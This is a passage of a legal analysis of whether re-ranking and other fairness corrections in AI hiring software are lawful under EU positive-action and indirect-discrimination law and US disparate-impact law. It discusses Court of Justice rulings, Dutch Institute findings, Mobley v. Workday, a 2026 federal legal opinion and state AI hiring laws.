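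But in its formal answer, the Court limited the guarantee of interviews to cases "where male and female candidates have equal qualifications", a condition that Hesse's rule did not contain. Müller does not mention this condition. It could mean only that everyone meets the advertised requirements, in which case B3 and A3 are equal despite their scores of .74 and .88. That reading would fit the Hesse rule as written and the purpose of interviews, which employers hold partly because they can't yet rank people reliably. But the same sentence separately requires the women to satisfy all the conditions for the post, so "equal qualifications" would be redundant if it meant only that. And in *Abrahamsson*, a few months later, the Court contrasted the Swedish rule with those in its three earlier cases, including *Badeck*, because the Swedish rule did not require equal qualifications. The stricter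 reading seems more likely to prevail, and under it A4 keeps his interview unless he and B2 are about equally good.

*Briheche* is a further obstacle, since access to an exam is also an opportunity. France's waiver excluded widowers altogether, while Hesse's rule only limited how many men could have an interview, but the difference is slight for the man just below the cut. Hesse's lawyers could also defend reserved training places by pointing out that men could train in the private sector, whereas A4 has no other route to this job.

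The argument also depends on how the recruiter uses the software's list. If the recruiter interviews all five people on the screen and judges them afresh, the list is much like Hesse's invitations. But if the recruiter contacts people in order and stops at the first suitable one, moving B1 from fifth to third may decide who gets the job, and the employer can no longer say that the move only gives B1 an opportunity.

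### Scholars who think fair hiring software breaks the law

Poe believes that much of the software now sold as fair is unlawful in the EU. He argues that when one group in the data has better measured qualifications on average than another, a system required to select both groups at similar rates must pass over some higher-rated people for lower-rated ones. The more strongly group membership correlates with the outcome the model predicts, the more people are passed over. Poe thinks it makes no difference whether the developer does this by editing the training data, changing what the model optimises or rearranging its output.

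He then connects this to *Marschall*, arguing that a model's accuracy is a measurable form of the objective assessment the Court requires, and that a constraint lowering accuracy to improve group balance is a measurable form of preference. Poe calls systems with such constraints "a high-tech evasion of law". A system that has already raised some people's scores and lowered others' cannot identify a genuine tie between them, so on his view the employer cannot claim to be breaking ties, and nobody has assessed the losing candidate individually.

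His later paper with a co-author, *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2024), makes a narrower claim against systems that force selection rates to be equal or nearly equal, including those built around the American four-fifths rule. Poe and El Mestari compare this requirement to a quota because even a model that predicted job performance perfectly would fail it if performance differed between the groups. They do not object to measuring selection rates, recruiting more widely, or removing a feature that produces a gap, even if the employer could have justified keeping it. Their claim therefore applies to the group minimum in the example, which makes the two selection rates equal, but not to dropping career gaps.

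Their conclusion about the group minimum follows fairly directly from *Abrahamsson* if the scores are accurate. That is a large assumption, and Weerts and colleagues reject the idea that an unmodified model is a neutral starting point. Poe also thinks the law probably forbids an employer to set a threshold for being qualified and then equalise the results among those who pass, but Hesse did more or less that with its interviews. He accepts the interview ruling because the interviews did not aim at a final result. He doesn't ask whether software that only draws up a shortlist could benefit from the same ruling, although many of the products he criticises are for pre-selection.

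Poe and El Mestari are, if anything, too lenient about ties. They suggest that an automatic preference can be proportionate as long as it gives way when candidates are not equally qualified. But Kalanke and Glissmann were equally qualified, and Bremen still lost the case. The savings clause protects an equally qualified man when something else about him favors choosing him.

### Leaving the last word to a recruiter

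Philipp Hacker's *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early study of algorithmic discrimination in EU law, is more permissive. Müller cites it for the idea that employers may use a fairness correction if a person then decides whether to apply it in each case. That decision would provide the flexibility that Bremen's law lacked. Poe accuses Hacker of conflating positive action, such as outreach, with positive discrimination, by which Poe means preferential treatment.

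Müller partly agrees with each side. He thinks methods that equalise outcomes between groups closely resemble quotas, and that private companies could be liable for using them. Any lawful correction would have to consider qualifications, which a rule that only equalises selection rates does not do. He also notes that requiring a human to make the decision would be a serious setback for developers who hoped to guarantee fairness by design.

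Hacker's solution fits *Marschall* well, but only if the recruiter can still help the person who loses. Under the group minimum, A4 ranks sixth and the screen shows only five candidates, so even a careful recruiter will consider the personal circumstances of the five candidates shown but not A4's. The review would have to come before the cut, and the recruiter would have to see A4 and B2 side by side, with an explanation of the software's proposed swap, and be able to refuse it. Human review also does not make up for a gap in merit. Gothenburg's rector considered the candidates personally and still made an unlawful appointment.

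### Women on company boards

EU law sometimes requires a preference. Directive 2022/2381, usually called the Women on Boards Directive, set a target for large listed companies. By June 30, 2026, the under-represented sex was to hold at least 40 percent of non-executive directorships, or 33 percent of all directorships if the member state chose that measure. Small and medium-sized companies are exempt.

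Under the directive, a company that misses the target has to change how it selects directors, but it does not have to appoint a woman regardless of qualifications. It must set clear and neutral criteria in advance, compare the candidates' qualifications individually, and apply the criteria throughout the process, including when it draws up a shortlist. Between equally qualified candidates, it must choose the one from the under-represented sex, unless reasons of greater legal weight favour the other in an exceptional case. An unsuccessful candidate can ask to see the criteria and the comparison. If a woman shows facts suggesting that she was as qualified as the man who got the seat, the company has to prove that it followed the rule.

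The directive makes the tie-break allowed in *Marschall* mandatory. Even when EU legislators set a target share of women and a deadline, they went no further than a tie-break with a savings clause. If the ten candidates were competing for a board seat, the company would have to compare B1 and A4 closely and might have to prefer B1. It could not rely on the directive to put B2 ahead of A4 if A4 was clearly better. Another diversity policy could justify an exception, so a man from an ethnic minority could sometimes win the tie.

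Member states could suspend these selection rules if they already had equally effective measures, so national law matters here too. The directive imposes no requirements for ordinary jobs, but it is useful evidence of what legislators thought the Court would accept.

### Eindhoven's vacancies for women

Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands went further. From July 2019, it opened its vacancies for permanent academic staff only to women for the first six months, and would consider men only if no suitable woman had applied by then. Under this policy, the university would have considered A1, who has the highest score of the ten candidates, only if all four women, B1 to B4, were unsuitable.

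Dutch law allows preferential treatment of women and ethnic minorities if it is proportionate to the disadvantage. After complaints, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in July 2020 that Eindhoven's programme went too far. The Institute accepted that women were seriously under-represented at the university, but the policy covered all academic jobs without distinguishing those where women were scarcest. The Institute's findings are not binding, but Eindhoven suspended the programme and brought it back in a narrower form.

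A company whose re-ranking software applies the same 40 percent minimum by default to engineers, accountants and personnel staff makes the same mistake as Eindhoven, even though its preference is far milder.

### How little the Court has decided on race

All the Court of Justice's positive action cases on hiring concern sex. Poe notes that scholars disagree about whether the Court would treat other grounds the same way. If the groups in the example are ethnic, the employer cannot use Article 157(4) or Article 23 of the Charter, because both are about sex. It has to rely on a national law under Article 5 of the race directive.

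The Court read the exception for sex strictly because it limits the individual right to equal treatment, and Article 5 limits the same right. An employer could still argue that Article 5 allows more than the exception for sex, because it does not mention under-representation and it allows measures to "compensate for disadvantages" of any kind linked to ethnic origin. The Court's reasoning in *Marschall*, that stereotypes work against equally qualified women, applies at least as well to a candidate with a foreign name.

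A case on religion suggests that the Court will not be more lenient. In *Cresco Investigation* (2019), Austria had made Good Friday a paid holiday only for members of four Christian churches. An employee outside those churches claimed extra pay for working that day. The Court considered whether the law was positive action under Directive 2000/78, whose wording closely matches the race directive's. It applied its usual proportionality test, and Austria's rule failed because other religious minorities had no equivalent right.

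An employer that re-ranks by ethnic origin should therefore expect roughly the *Marschall* test, with less certainty about each part of it. For example, Hesse could count the women in each pay bracket, but an employer with few reliable records of its staff's ethnic origin may be unable to show that group B is under-represented.

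## The EU argument that many corrections are not positive action

An employer needs the exception for positive action only if its correction favours someone. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts and colleagues argue that many corrections favour no one. Whether re-ranking favours B2 depends on what the new list is compared with. Lawyers usually compare it with the list the software produced first, which treats that list as neutral. If the first list already put group B at an unlawful disadvantage, moving B2 up only removes a disadvantage that the employer had a duty to deal with anyway. The employer would then not need the exception, and the conditions from *Marschall* and *Abrahamsson* would not apply. Kim makes a parallel argument about US law.

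### The duty to avoid indirect discrimination

The duty comes from the ban on indirect discrimination, which the European Court of Justice set out in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986). A German department store had excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme. The rule did not mention sex, but far more women than men worked part-time, so the store had to justify it.

According to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, a claimant must show that a practice has caused or is likely to cause a particular harm, that the harm falls significantly on a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with what happens to others in a similar situation. She can use statistics but does not have to. Once she has shown this, the burden of proof moves to the employer, which can dispute her evidence or justify the practice.

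To justify the practice, the employer must show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. "Appropriate" means that the practice achieves the aim. "Necessary" means that nothing less harmful would work as well, and that the harm is not out of proportion to the aim. In *Kalliri* (2017), the Greek police had rejected applicants shorter than 1.70 metres, which excluded far more women than men. The Court accepted that some police work requires physical fitness, but pointed out that the police could test fitness directly, which would disadvantage women less.

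Direct discrimination has no general defence of this kind. The law allows one for indirect discrimination because almost any useful criterion affects some groups more than others, and banning all such criteria would leave employers little to choose by. For example, an employer may reject people who don't speak Dutch if the job involves many Dutch customers, according to *Wat is nodig om discriminatie door algoritmes bij werving en selectie*, a factsheet by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens). The employer must also be able to explain the distinction, the Institute adds, which is hard if it comes from an opaque algorithm. When a rule uses sex or ethnic origin itself, legislators have already decided that the characteristic is not an acceptable reason. Direct discrimination in EU law does not require intent, as Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues explain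 in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023).

An employer that tries to obey one ban can therefore break the other. A4's claim of direct discrimination is harder for the employer to defend against than B2's claim of indirect discrimination.

### Where a ranking can go wrong

Weerts and colleagues think people wrongly assume neutrality at three stages, starting with the data. If a model learned from a recruiter's discriminatory decisions, its decisions are discriminatory too. But the data can also be a correct record of an unequal world, for instance if schools steered girls away from technical subjects and fewer women now have technical skills.

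An experimental recruiting tool at Amazon marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess team. The company had mostly hired men for technical jobs. Weerts and colleagues noted in 2023 that either explanation could account for this.

The model itself can also be less accurate for one group, for instance because it had few B workers to learn from. Weerts and colleagues class training on extra B cases as preventing discrimination, since it need not make the predictions for group A worse. They warn, however, that it can distort the scores if success rates differ between the groups.

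Finally, someone has to decide how to use the predictions, because they do not determine a policy on their own. Austria's public employment service gave less support to the job seekers with the best and the worst prospects, while Sweden uses similar predictions to give more help to those with the worst. The number of candidates a recruiter sees is also a choice. Showing seven instead of five would raise the ratio of selection rates from 0.375 to 0.6 without changing the order. The Court of Justice tends to prefer remedies that extend a benefit. In *Milkova* (2017), it said that the disadvantaged group should get what the favoured group already has.

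### The ruling on a dating app

The closest ruling in favour of this argument is about Breeze, a Dutch dating app with roughly 30,000 active users a month. Breeze shows each user only a few profiles a day and favours those most likely to lead to a match. The company suspected that its algorithm showed dark-skinned and non-Dutch users less often than others. In 2023 it asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could correct this, and whether doing so would count as preferential treatment.

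The Institute found no direct discrimination because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity and no access to users' photographs. It did find an indirect disadvantage, and said Breeze had to prevent it because the company had offered no justification. Raising the chances of dark-skinned users for this purpose would not be positive discrimination, because it would give them a more equal position rather than a privileged one. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, regard this as the main lesson of the ruling.

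The situation resembles re-ranking, because showing one profile more often means showing another less. But the ruling is only advisory, and nobody who lost exposure took part in the case. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius also point out that the Institute relied on Breeze's own suspicions without a statistical analysis, and that Breeze might have been able to justify its algorithm. The difficulty in *Abrahamsson* was that the rejected candidate was better qualified for the job, and a dating app has no equivalent of that.

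In February 2025, the Institute applied the same duty to job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness had placed real job ads on Facebook in several countries. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9 percent of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6 percent of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. Facebook's owner, Meta, could not rebut the presumption of indirect discrimination. According to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025), the Institute said that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. The ruling helps an employer that wants to advertise elsewhere to reach the women Facebook missed, because doing so would offset a skew that the Institute considers unlawful. It gives less support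 for reordering people who have already applied.

### One list with two possible causes

Suppose, as Kim does, that supervisors underrated B workers, and that the model learned from their ratings and now scores every B applicant .05 too low. The employer could not justify the original list by showing that the model predicts ratings accurately, because the ratings are wrong. Correcting the error raises B2's score to .87 and produces the same top five as the group minimum. A4, with .86, loses the place to a slightly stronger candidate. According to the argument in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, the employer has prevented discrimination.

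Now suppose the scores are accurate, and B candidates score lower because they went to worse schools or spent years caring for children. The group minimum still selects the same five people, but this time A4 loses the place to a weaker candidate. That is positive action, and *Abrahamsson* probably forbids it.

The employer may not have a duty to act in this case either. Weerts and colleagues accept that the employer can more easily justify a gap that reflects real differences, including differences in education that past discrimination helped to cause. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, the Court held that the store did not have to design its pension scheme around its workers' family responsibilities.

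A model may correctly predict that people with career gaps will leave sooner, but if the job does not depend on long service, the employer will struggle to show that using the prediction is necessary. Removing it would then count as preventing discrimination rather than as positive action, even though nothing was wrong with the data.

| Method | Faulty ratings lowered B's scores | Scores are accurate, and schooling or care duties explain the gap |
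|---|---|---|
| Group minimum | Prevention if it matches the error, but open to a direct discrimination claim | Positive action, probably unlawful |
| Score adjustment (+.05 for B) | Prevention if the error is .05, but open to the same claim | Positive action, probably unlawful |
| Tie-break (gaps up to .01) | Corrects too little, because B2 stays off the screen | Positive action, lawful only with a savings clause and the other conditions |
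| Model replacement | Prevention, and the safest correction | Prevention if it removes something the job does not require |
| Wider recruitment | Lawful outreach, but new B applicants get faulty scores too | Lawful outreach |

### Proving the error and matching it

The employer needs evidence from outside the ranking to show which explanation is right. It could compare supervisors' ratings with sales or output records. If B workers received lower ratings than other workers with the same output, that would be good evidence of bias. Published research on similar ratings would help, but a court might doubt that it applied to this workplace.

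B2 could start a case with less evidence. In 2022, a Dutch student with dark skin complained that exam software often failed to recognise her face. The Institute presumed indirect discrimination from her experience and from research showing that face recognition performs worse on dark skin. A year later, de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius report, her university rebutted the presumption by proving that the software had put her at no greater disadvantage than light-skinned students. An employer that re-ranks on suspicion alone could likewise find out later that it had no error to correct. If A4 sued and showed that the software had used group labels, the employer would probably have to prove the error.

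The size of the error also matters. If the model underrates group B by .03, B2's correct score is .85, and A4 should keep fifth place. The group minimum would still remove A4 from fifth place, because it depends on B's share of the applicants, not on the error. Even if the error is .05, the minimum overcorrects slightly further down the ranking, where it puts B3, with a corrected score of .79, in eighth place ahead of A6, who has .80.

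An average error may not apply to every person either. If B1's score is .10 too low and B2's is correct, B1 should rank first with .95 and A4 should stay in fifth place.

Weerts and colleagues recognise this problem. They think forcing equal selection rates is unlikely to fix faulty data, because the method does not account for who was underrated. It also assumes that faulty data explain the whole gap, when workplaces with biased ratings usually have other inequalities too. A correction that starts as prevention can therefore become positive action. They would rather replace the ratings with a better measure, collect different data or model the error explicitly. Poe and El Mestari, who oppose forcing equal selection rates, also accept removing features that cause a gap. The two sides therefore disagree less about replacing models than about corrections that use group labels.

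### The candidate who loses a place

A4 objects that the software treated B2 better because of group membership. EU law has no exception that allows direct discrimination in order to prevent indirect discrimination, so A4 can argue that describing the correction as prevention does not justify it.

The best reply is that A4 and B2 were not in comparable situations. The law forbids treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation, and if the model underrates only B2, a raw score of .82 indicates a stronger candidate when it belongs to B2 than it would if it belonged to A4. Weerts and colleagues, like Kim, consider the advantage one group gets from biased ratings of another unfair.

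The reply is strongest when the employer replaces the model, because the new model scores A4 and B2 with the same formula. A4 could still claim indirect discrimination against group A, but the employer could answer that the new model measures performance better.

The argument is less convincing for a bonus. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court rejected the use of sex as a proxy for factors such as life expectancy and driving behaviour in setting insurance premiums. Weerts and colleagues themselves think that raising a score because of a protected characteristic would almost certainly be unlawful without a causal connection between the characteristic and what the model predicts, even if it made the scores more accurate. The employer could argue that this connection exists here, since the model predicts ratings that supervisors lowered because of group membership. But that explains the average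 error, not the size of the error in B2's own score. A group minimum is even harder to defend because it is not tied to the error. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that no case law deals specifically with corrections to algorithms, so A4's claim remains open.

### Why EU courts have no fixed threshold

EU law does not say how large a gap between groups may be, which makes compliance harder for developers. Wachter and colleagues argue that the law deliberately leaves this to judges, an approach they call "contextual equality". Judges decide case by case which people to compare, how serious the harm is and which evidence counts. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women had worked long enough to qualify for compensation if they were dismissed. The Court did not think the percentage of women was considerably smaller, but it did not say how large the difference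 would have to be.

The result can depend heavily on which candidates are compared. Across all ten candidates, the ratio of selection rates is 0.375. Suppose the job requires a licence that B3 and B4 do not have. Of the eight candidates with a licence, four of the six from group A and one of the two from group B reach the screen, so the ratio is 0.75. A judge would have to decide whether the job requires the licence before choosing between these figures. The employer should not use the model's score to decide who is comparable, because that would hide any errors in the score.

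Wachter and colleagues propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard statistic. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those selected, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Among the licence holders, group B has one of the five places on the screen and one of the three below it. They offer the statistic as evidence that a judge would still have to interpret. A vendor that builds a 40 percent minimum into its product makes the judge's choices in advance for every customer.

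Dutch guidance takes a similar position. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Institute, states that fairness statistics can never replace a court's assessment. The Institute's summary, *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), advises organisations to find the cause of a gap before they correct it. It warns that methods that maximise accuracy under a fairness constraint usually ignore the cause, so they are often ineffective and can make discrimination worse.

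The Institute also recommends keeping protected characteristics out of an algorithm's criteria to avoid direct discrimination. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with a group minimum, even though the Institute allowed Breeze to raise the chances of dark-skinned users. An employer that cannot find a way to remove an unjustified gap is not allowed to use the algorithm.

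## Duties to reduce unequal outcomes and the data they call for

US employers also take a legal risk if they leave a lopsided list unchanged, because candidate B2 may have a disparate impact claim. The Trump administration has largely stopped bringing such claims, but applicants still can, and several states have strengthened their own laws. In the EU, the AI Act will require companies that sell recruitment software to check for bias, but data protection law restricts the data on ethnic origin they would need to do so.

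### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Until 1965, Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, hired Black workers only into its lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring two aptitude tests, as well as a high-school diploma, for new hires in the better departments. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of its Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) because neither requirement had much to do with job performance.

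In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court made disparate impact claims harder to win by leaving the burden of persuasion on the workers throughout the case. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote the procedure for proving these claims into Title VII.

If an employer used the model behind the ten-candidate list for 1,000 vacancies, with the same result each time, 4,000 of 6,000 applicants from group A would reach a recruiter's screen, compared with 1,000 of 4,000 from group B. At the first step, the rejected B applicants would have to prove what caused the disparity. They could identify the deduction for career gaps as the cause, or the whole model if nobody can separate its parts for analysis. At the second step, the employer would have to show business necessity. A study showing that the scores predict job performance would help, but one showing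 that they predict recruiters' clicks would not help much. At the third step, the applicants would need a workable alternative with a smaller disparity.

A model without the career-gap deduction could be that alternative, but a group minimum almost certainly could not, because an employer can hardly have a duty to adopt a practice that Title VII otherwise forbids. Disparate impact law therefore gives employers much more reason to replace a model than to re-rank candidates.

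The remedies for the two kinds of claim also differ. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, and caps them at $300,000 per person for the largest employers. A4 could ask for these damages, while B2 could receive back pay and a court order. But B2's claim can cover 3,000 rejected people, so it may worry an employer more, even though each person would receive less.

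### A balanced total does not excuse an unfair step

A group minimum may not protect an employer from claims from B2's side, even though half of each group now reaches the screen. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982).

Connecticut required state employees to pass a written exam to become permanent supervisors in its welfare department. Black candidates failed far more often than white ones. The state then chose among those who had passed, using a procedure that favoured Black candidates.

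| Stage | Black candidates (48) | White candidates (259) | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued. The state argued that its overall results, the "bottom line", favoured Black candidates. The Court held by five votes to four that this was no defence. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII protects the individual's opportunity to compete, so the state could not make up for an unjustified barrier by treating other Black candidates well.

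Suppose B3 on the example list lost .15 for a career gap that has no bearing on the job. Without the deduction, B3 would have scored .89 and come third. The group minimum moves B1 and B2 up but leaves B3 in eighth place, so B3's complaint about the deduction is as strong as it was before the re-ranking.

The employer can try to distinguish the case. The Connecticut exam had a pass mark that ended a candidacy, while a score by itself excludes nobody, and the only cut on the example list comes after the software sorts the candidates. That argument has some force if the employer treats scoring and re-ranking as one process. However, the 1991 Act lets a court treat several elements as one practice only if nobody can separate them for analysis, and a vendor can separate these two by switching re-ranking off and running the list again. The argument also fails for anyone the software dropped before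 scoring, for instance under a rule against applicants who had been out of work for a year, because re-ranking can't return them to the list.

### The case against Workday

The most important test of these rules on recruitment software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which has run for almost four years without a trial. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One application, sent at 12:55 a.m., was rejected in less than an hour. In February 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

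Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday but let most of the second proceed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer, and Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional task of deciding whom to reject and whom to advance. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, no one would be liable when the employer did not know.

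Lin's reasoning would also help A4. A vendor that turns on a group minimum by default, without telling its customers, has taken over the same function and used race or sex to perform it. Lin refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. A service such as LinkedIn Recruiter, which people use to search for candidates, fits that description better.

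The claims that survived rest on disparate impact. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but accepted that the number and timing of the rejections, together with allegations of biased training data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for reasons other than his qualifications. In May 2025 she let him notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for that step a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined.

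Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age statute does not let job applicants bring this kind of claim, but Lin refused to dismiss the claim, HR Dive reported. On June 22 she ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are both in other states, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs proceed with a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it improperly.

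On September 14 the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify classes of applicants. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, and that employers made more than 27 million offers.

Workday replied on November 10 with two filings, one opposing the classes and one seeking to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both. The plaintiffs challenge three features: one compares a CV with a job posting, one measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and one brings up past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built them from different data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on,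 and that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that the software scored them. It also says applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

The last point is the most damaging if it is true, because a feature that changes nothing cannot have caused a disparity. But stories of rejection are weak evidence of rates. Most applicants don't get most jobs, with or without software, so a feature could halve one group's chances and leave nearly every story the same. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

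### The federal government changes sides

The EEOC (2024) filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024. A year later President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the statute on federally funded programmes.

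An executive order cannot remove disparate impact liability from Title VII, but the Office of Legal Counsel reinterpreted it in an opinion of June 9, 2026. The office argues that liability for unequal results pressures employers to make decisions by race, which the government may not encourage. To avoid finding the provision invalid, the office reads disparate impact as a tool for exposing probable intentional discrimination and adds three limits.

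Under the first, an employer could establish business necessity by showing only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and ordinary requirements would be presumed job-related. Under the second, plaintiffs would have to meet a stricter standard for proving causation and support their claim of causation with facts from the first complaint onwards. Under the third, any alternative would have to serve the employer's goals equally well, including on cost, and a reasonable dispute about this would be resolved in the employer's favour.

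Under these limits, B2 would probably lose. An employer could say that people with career gaps might leave sooner, and B2 would have to show that this was irrational. A replacement model that predicts performance equally well but costs more to run would not count as an alternative.

The opinion fits the statute poorly in two places. Its examples of presumptively job-related requirements include aptitude tests and high-school graduation, both of which the Court struck down in *Griggs*. For the rule on costs, it relies on *Wards Cove*, decided on June 5, 1989, but the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on June 4, 1989. The office also cites a 1988 opinion with similar wording, but only four justices joined that part. The office's constitutional argument is more serious, because the Supreme Court has left open since the New Haven firefighters'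 case whether disparate impact law can survive an equal protection challenge.

The office also says that majority groups can bring disparate impact claims and that racial diversity can never count as a business necessity. If an employer adopts a new model and group A's selection rate falls sharply, A4 could try to bring such a claim without proving any racial motive. The employer would then have to defend the new model by showing how well it predicts performance.

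The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and a later administration can withdraw it. An applicant must still file a charge with the EEOC, but can ask for permission to sue if the EEOC has not acted within 180 days. The office also expressly excludes age discrimination from the opinion, so its reasoning does not cover the 15,000 people in the age claim against Workday.

### Whether software makes unequal results easier to prove

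Private plaintiffs have to do without the government's investigators, and many scholars think algorithms make their task harder still. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue the opposite. (The first author is Yunsieg Kim, not the Pauline Kim who defends race-aware corrections.)

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women tried to sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotion. They lost because thousands of managers had made separate decisions in different ways, and the women could not point to one practice that affected them all. A ranking model applies the same criteria to everyone, so it can be that practice. A plaintiff's expert can also run the model again with one input changed, which nobody can do with a manager, whose reasons for a decision mix stated criteria with habit and mood. If the model is a black box, the expert can still compare its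 inputs with its outputs, and the employer will have more trouble explaining why the job requires the model.

The argument is strongest on alternatives. A lawyer has to speculate about whether a manager could have judged differently, but an expert can test a model by removing career gaps from its inputs, retraining it, and measuring both its accuracy and the gap in outcomes between groups.

Kim and Eisler admit that few such cases have succeeded, which they attribute to missing information. Applicants rarely know that software ranked them, and they see only their own result. In one of the few settlements, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to resolve an EEOC case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. To find more cases, Kim and Eisler propose letting testers send in invented applications, requiring employers to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators the right to demand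 totals without source code. They compare the reporting requirement to the federal form on which larger employers report the race and sex of their staff, though that form does not cover applicants.

*Mobley* supports them only in part. They cite Lin's description of Workday's system as a "unified policy", but she wrote that at an early stage, under a lenient standard, and Workday's latest filings dispute it. A product that each of 11,500 customers can configure may be closer to the individual discretion of Wal-Mart's managers than the theory allows. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. Rerunning a model can reveal a gap between groups only if someone knows which group each applicant belongs to.

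Kim and Eisler concede that if a plaintiff finds a disparity, correcting it may require the employer to consider protected groups, which the Supreme Court increasingly restricts. They hope that a neutral procedure for finding disparities would be easier to defend. That seems right, but Banks and colleagues' warning about switching models would still apply to correcting them.

### State laws on hiring software

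States can enforce their own discrimination laws without federal agencies, and several have extended those laws to software. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, apply the state's ban on job discrimination to automated decisions. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias and how it responded to the results, so an employer that measures a gap and ignores it has created evidence for B2. Separate state privacy rules require risk assessments but, as Kim and Eisler note, do not require companies to file results broken down by group.

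California's constitution also limits the remedy. Since voters approved Proposition 209 in 1996, it has barred public employers from giving preference by race or sex. A California city could replace its model but could not lawfully use a group minimum, even if *Weber* and *Johnson* would have protected the minimum under Title VII.

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination", including in recruitment. It also forbids using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups and requires employers to tell people when they use AI. The clause on effects does not mention a business necessity defence, and it is unclear whether courts will read one into it. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that expressly cover automated hiring tools. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*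 (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit and publication of the results, but it sets no maximum gap between groups. For software that scores people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. On the example list the median is .84. Four of six A candidates and one of four B candidates score above it, so the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.375. Re-ranking with a group minimum leaves the scores unchanged, so an employer could re-rank until both groups reach the screen at equal rates and still have to publish 0.375 for its model. Enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had found one problem at 32 companies where the comptroller's auditors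 found 17 possible violations.

Colorado went further in 2024 and then retreated. Its AI Act would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact. The definition excluded AI used solely to expand a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. That exemption fits wider recruitment well, but it fits a group minimum poorly because a minimum adds nobody to the pool. A state exemption also could not have protected an employer from A4's claim under Title VII.

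The Act never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026, and an executive order of December 2025 singled it out as a state law that could force AI to give false results. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department joined the case that month and argued that the Act violated the Equal Protection Clause, partly because it permitted discrimination for the sake of diversity. In May the legislature replaced the Act before any court had ruled on that argument. The new law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, drops the duty of care and the exemption, and mainly requires notices, explanations and a chance to have a person review a bad result.

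### What the AI Act asks of recruitment software

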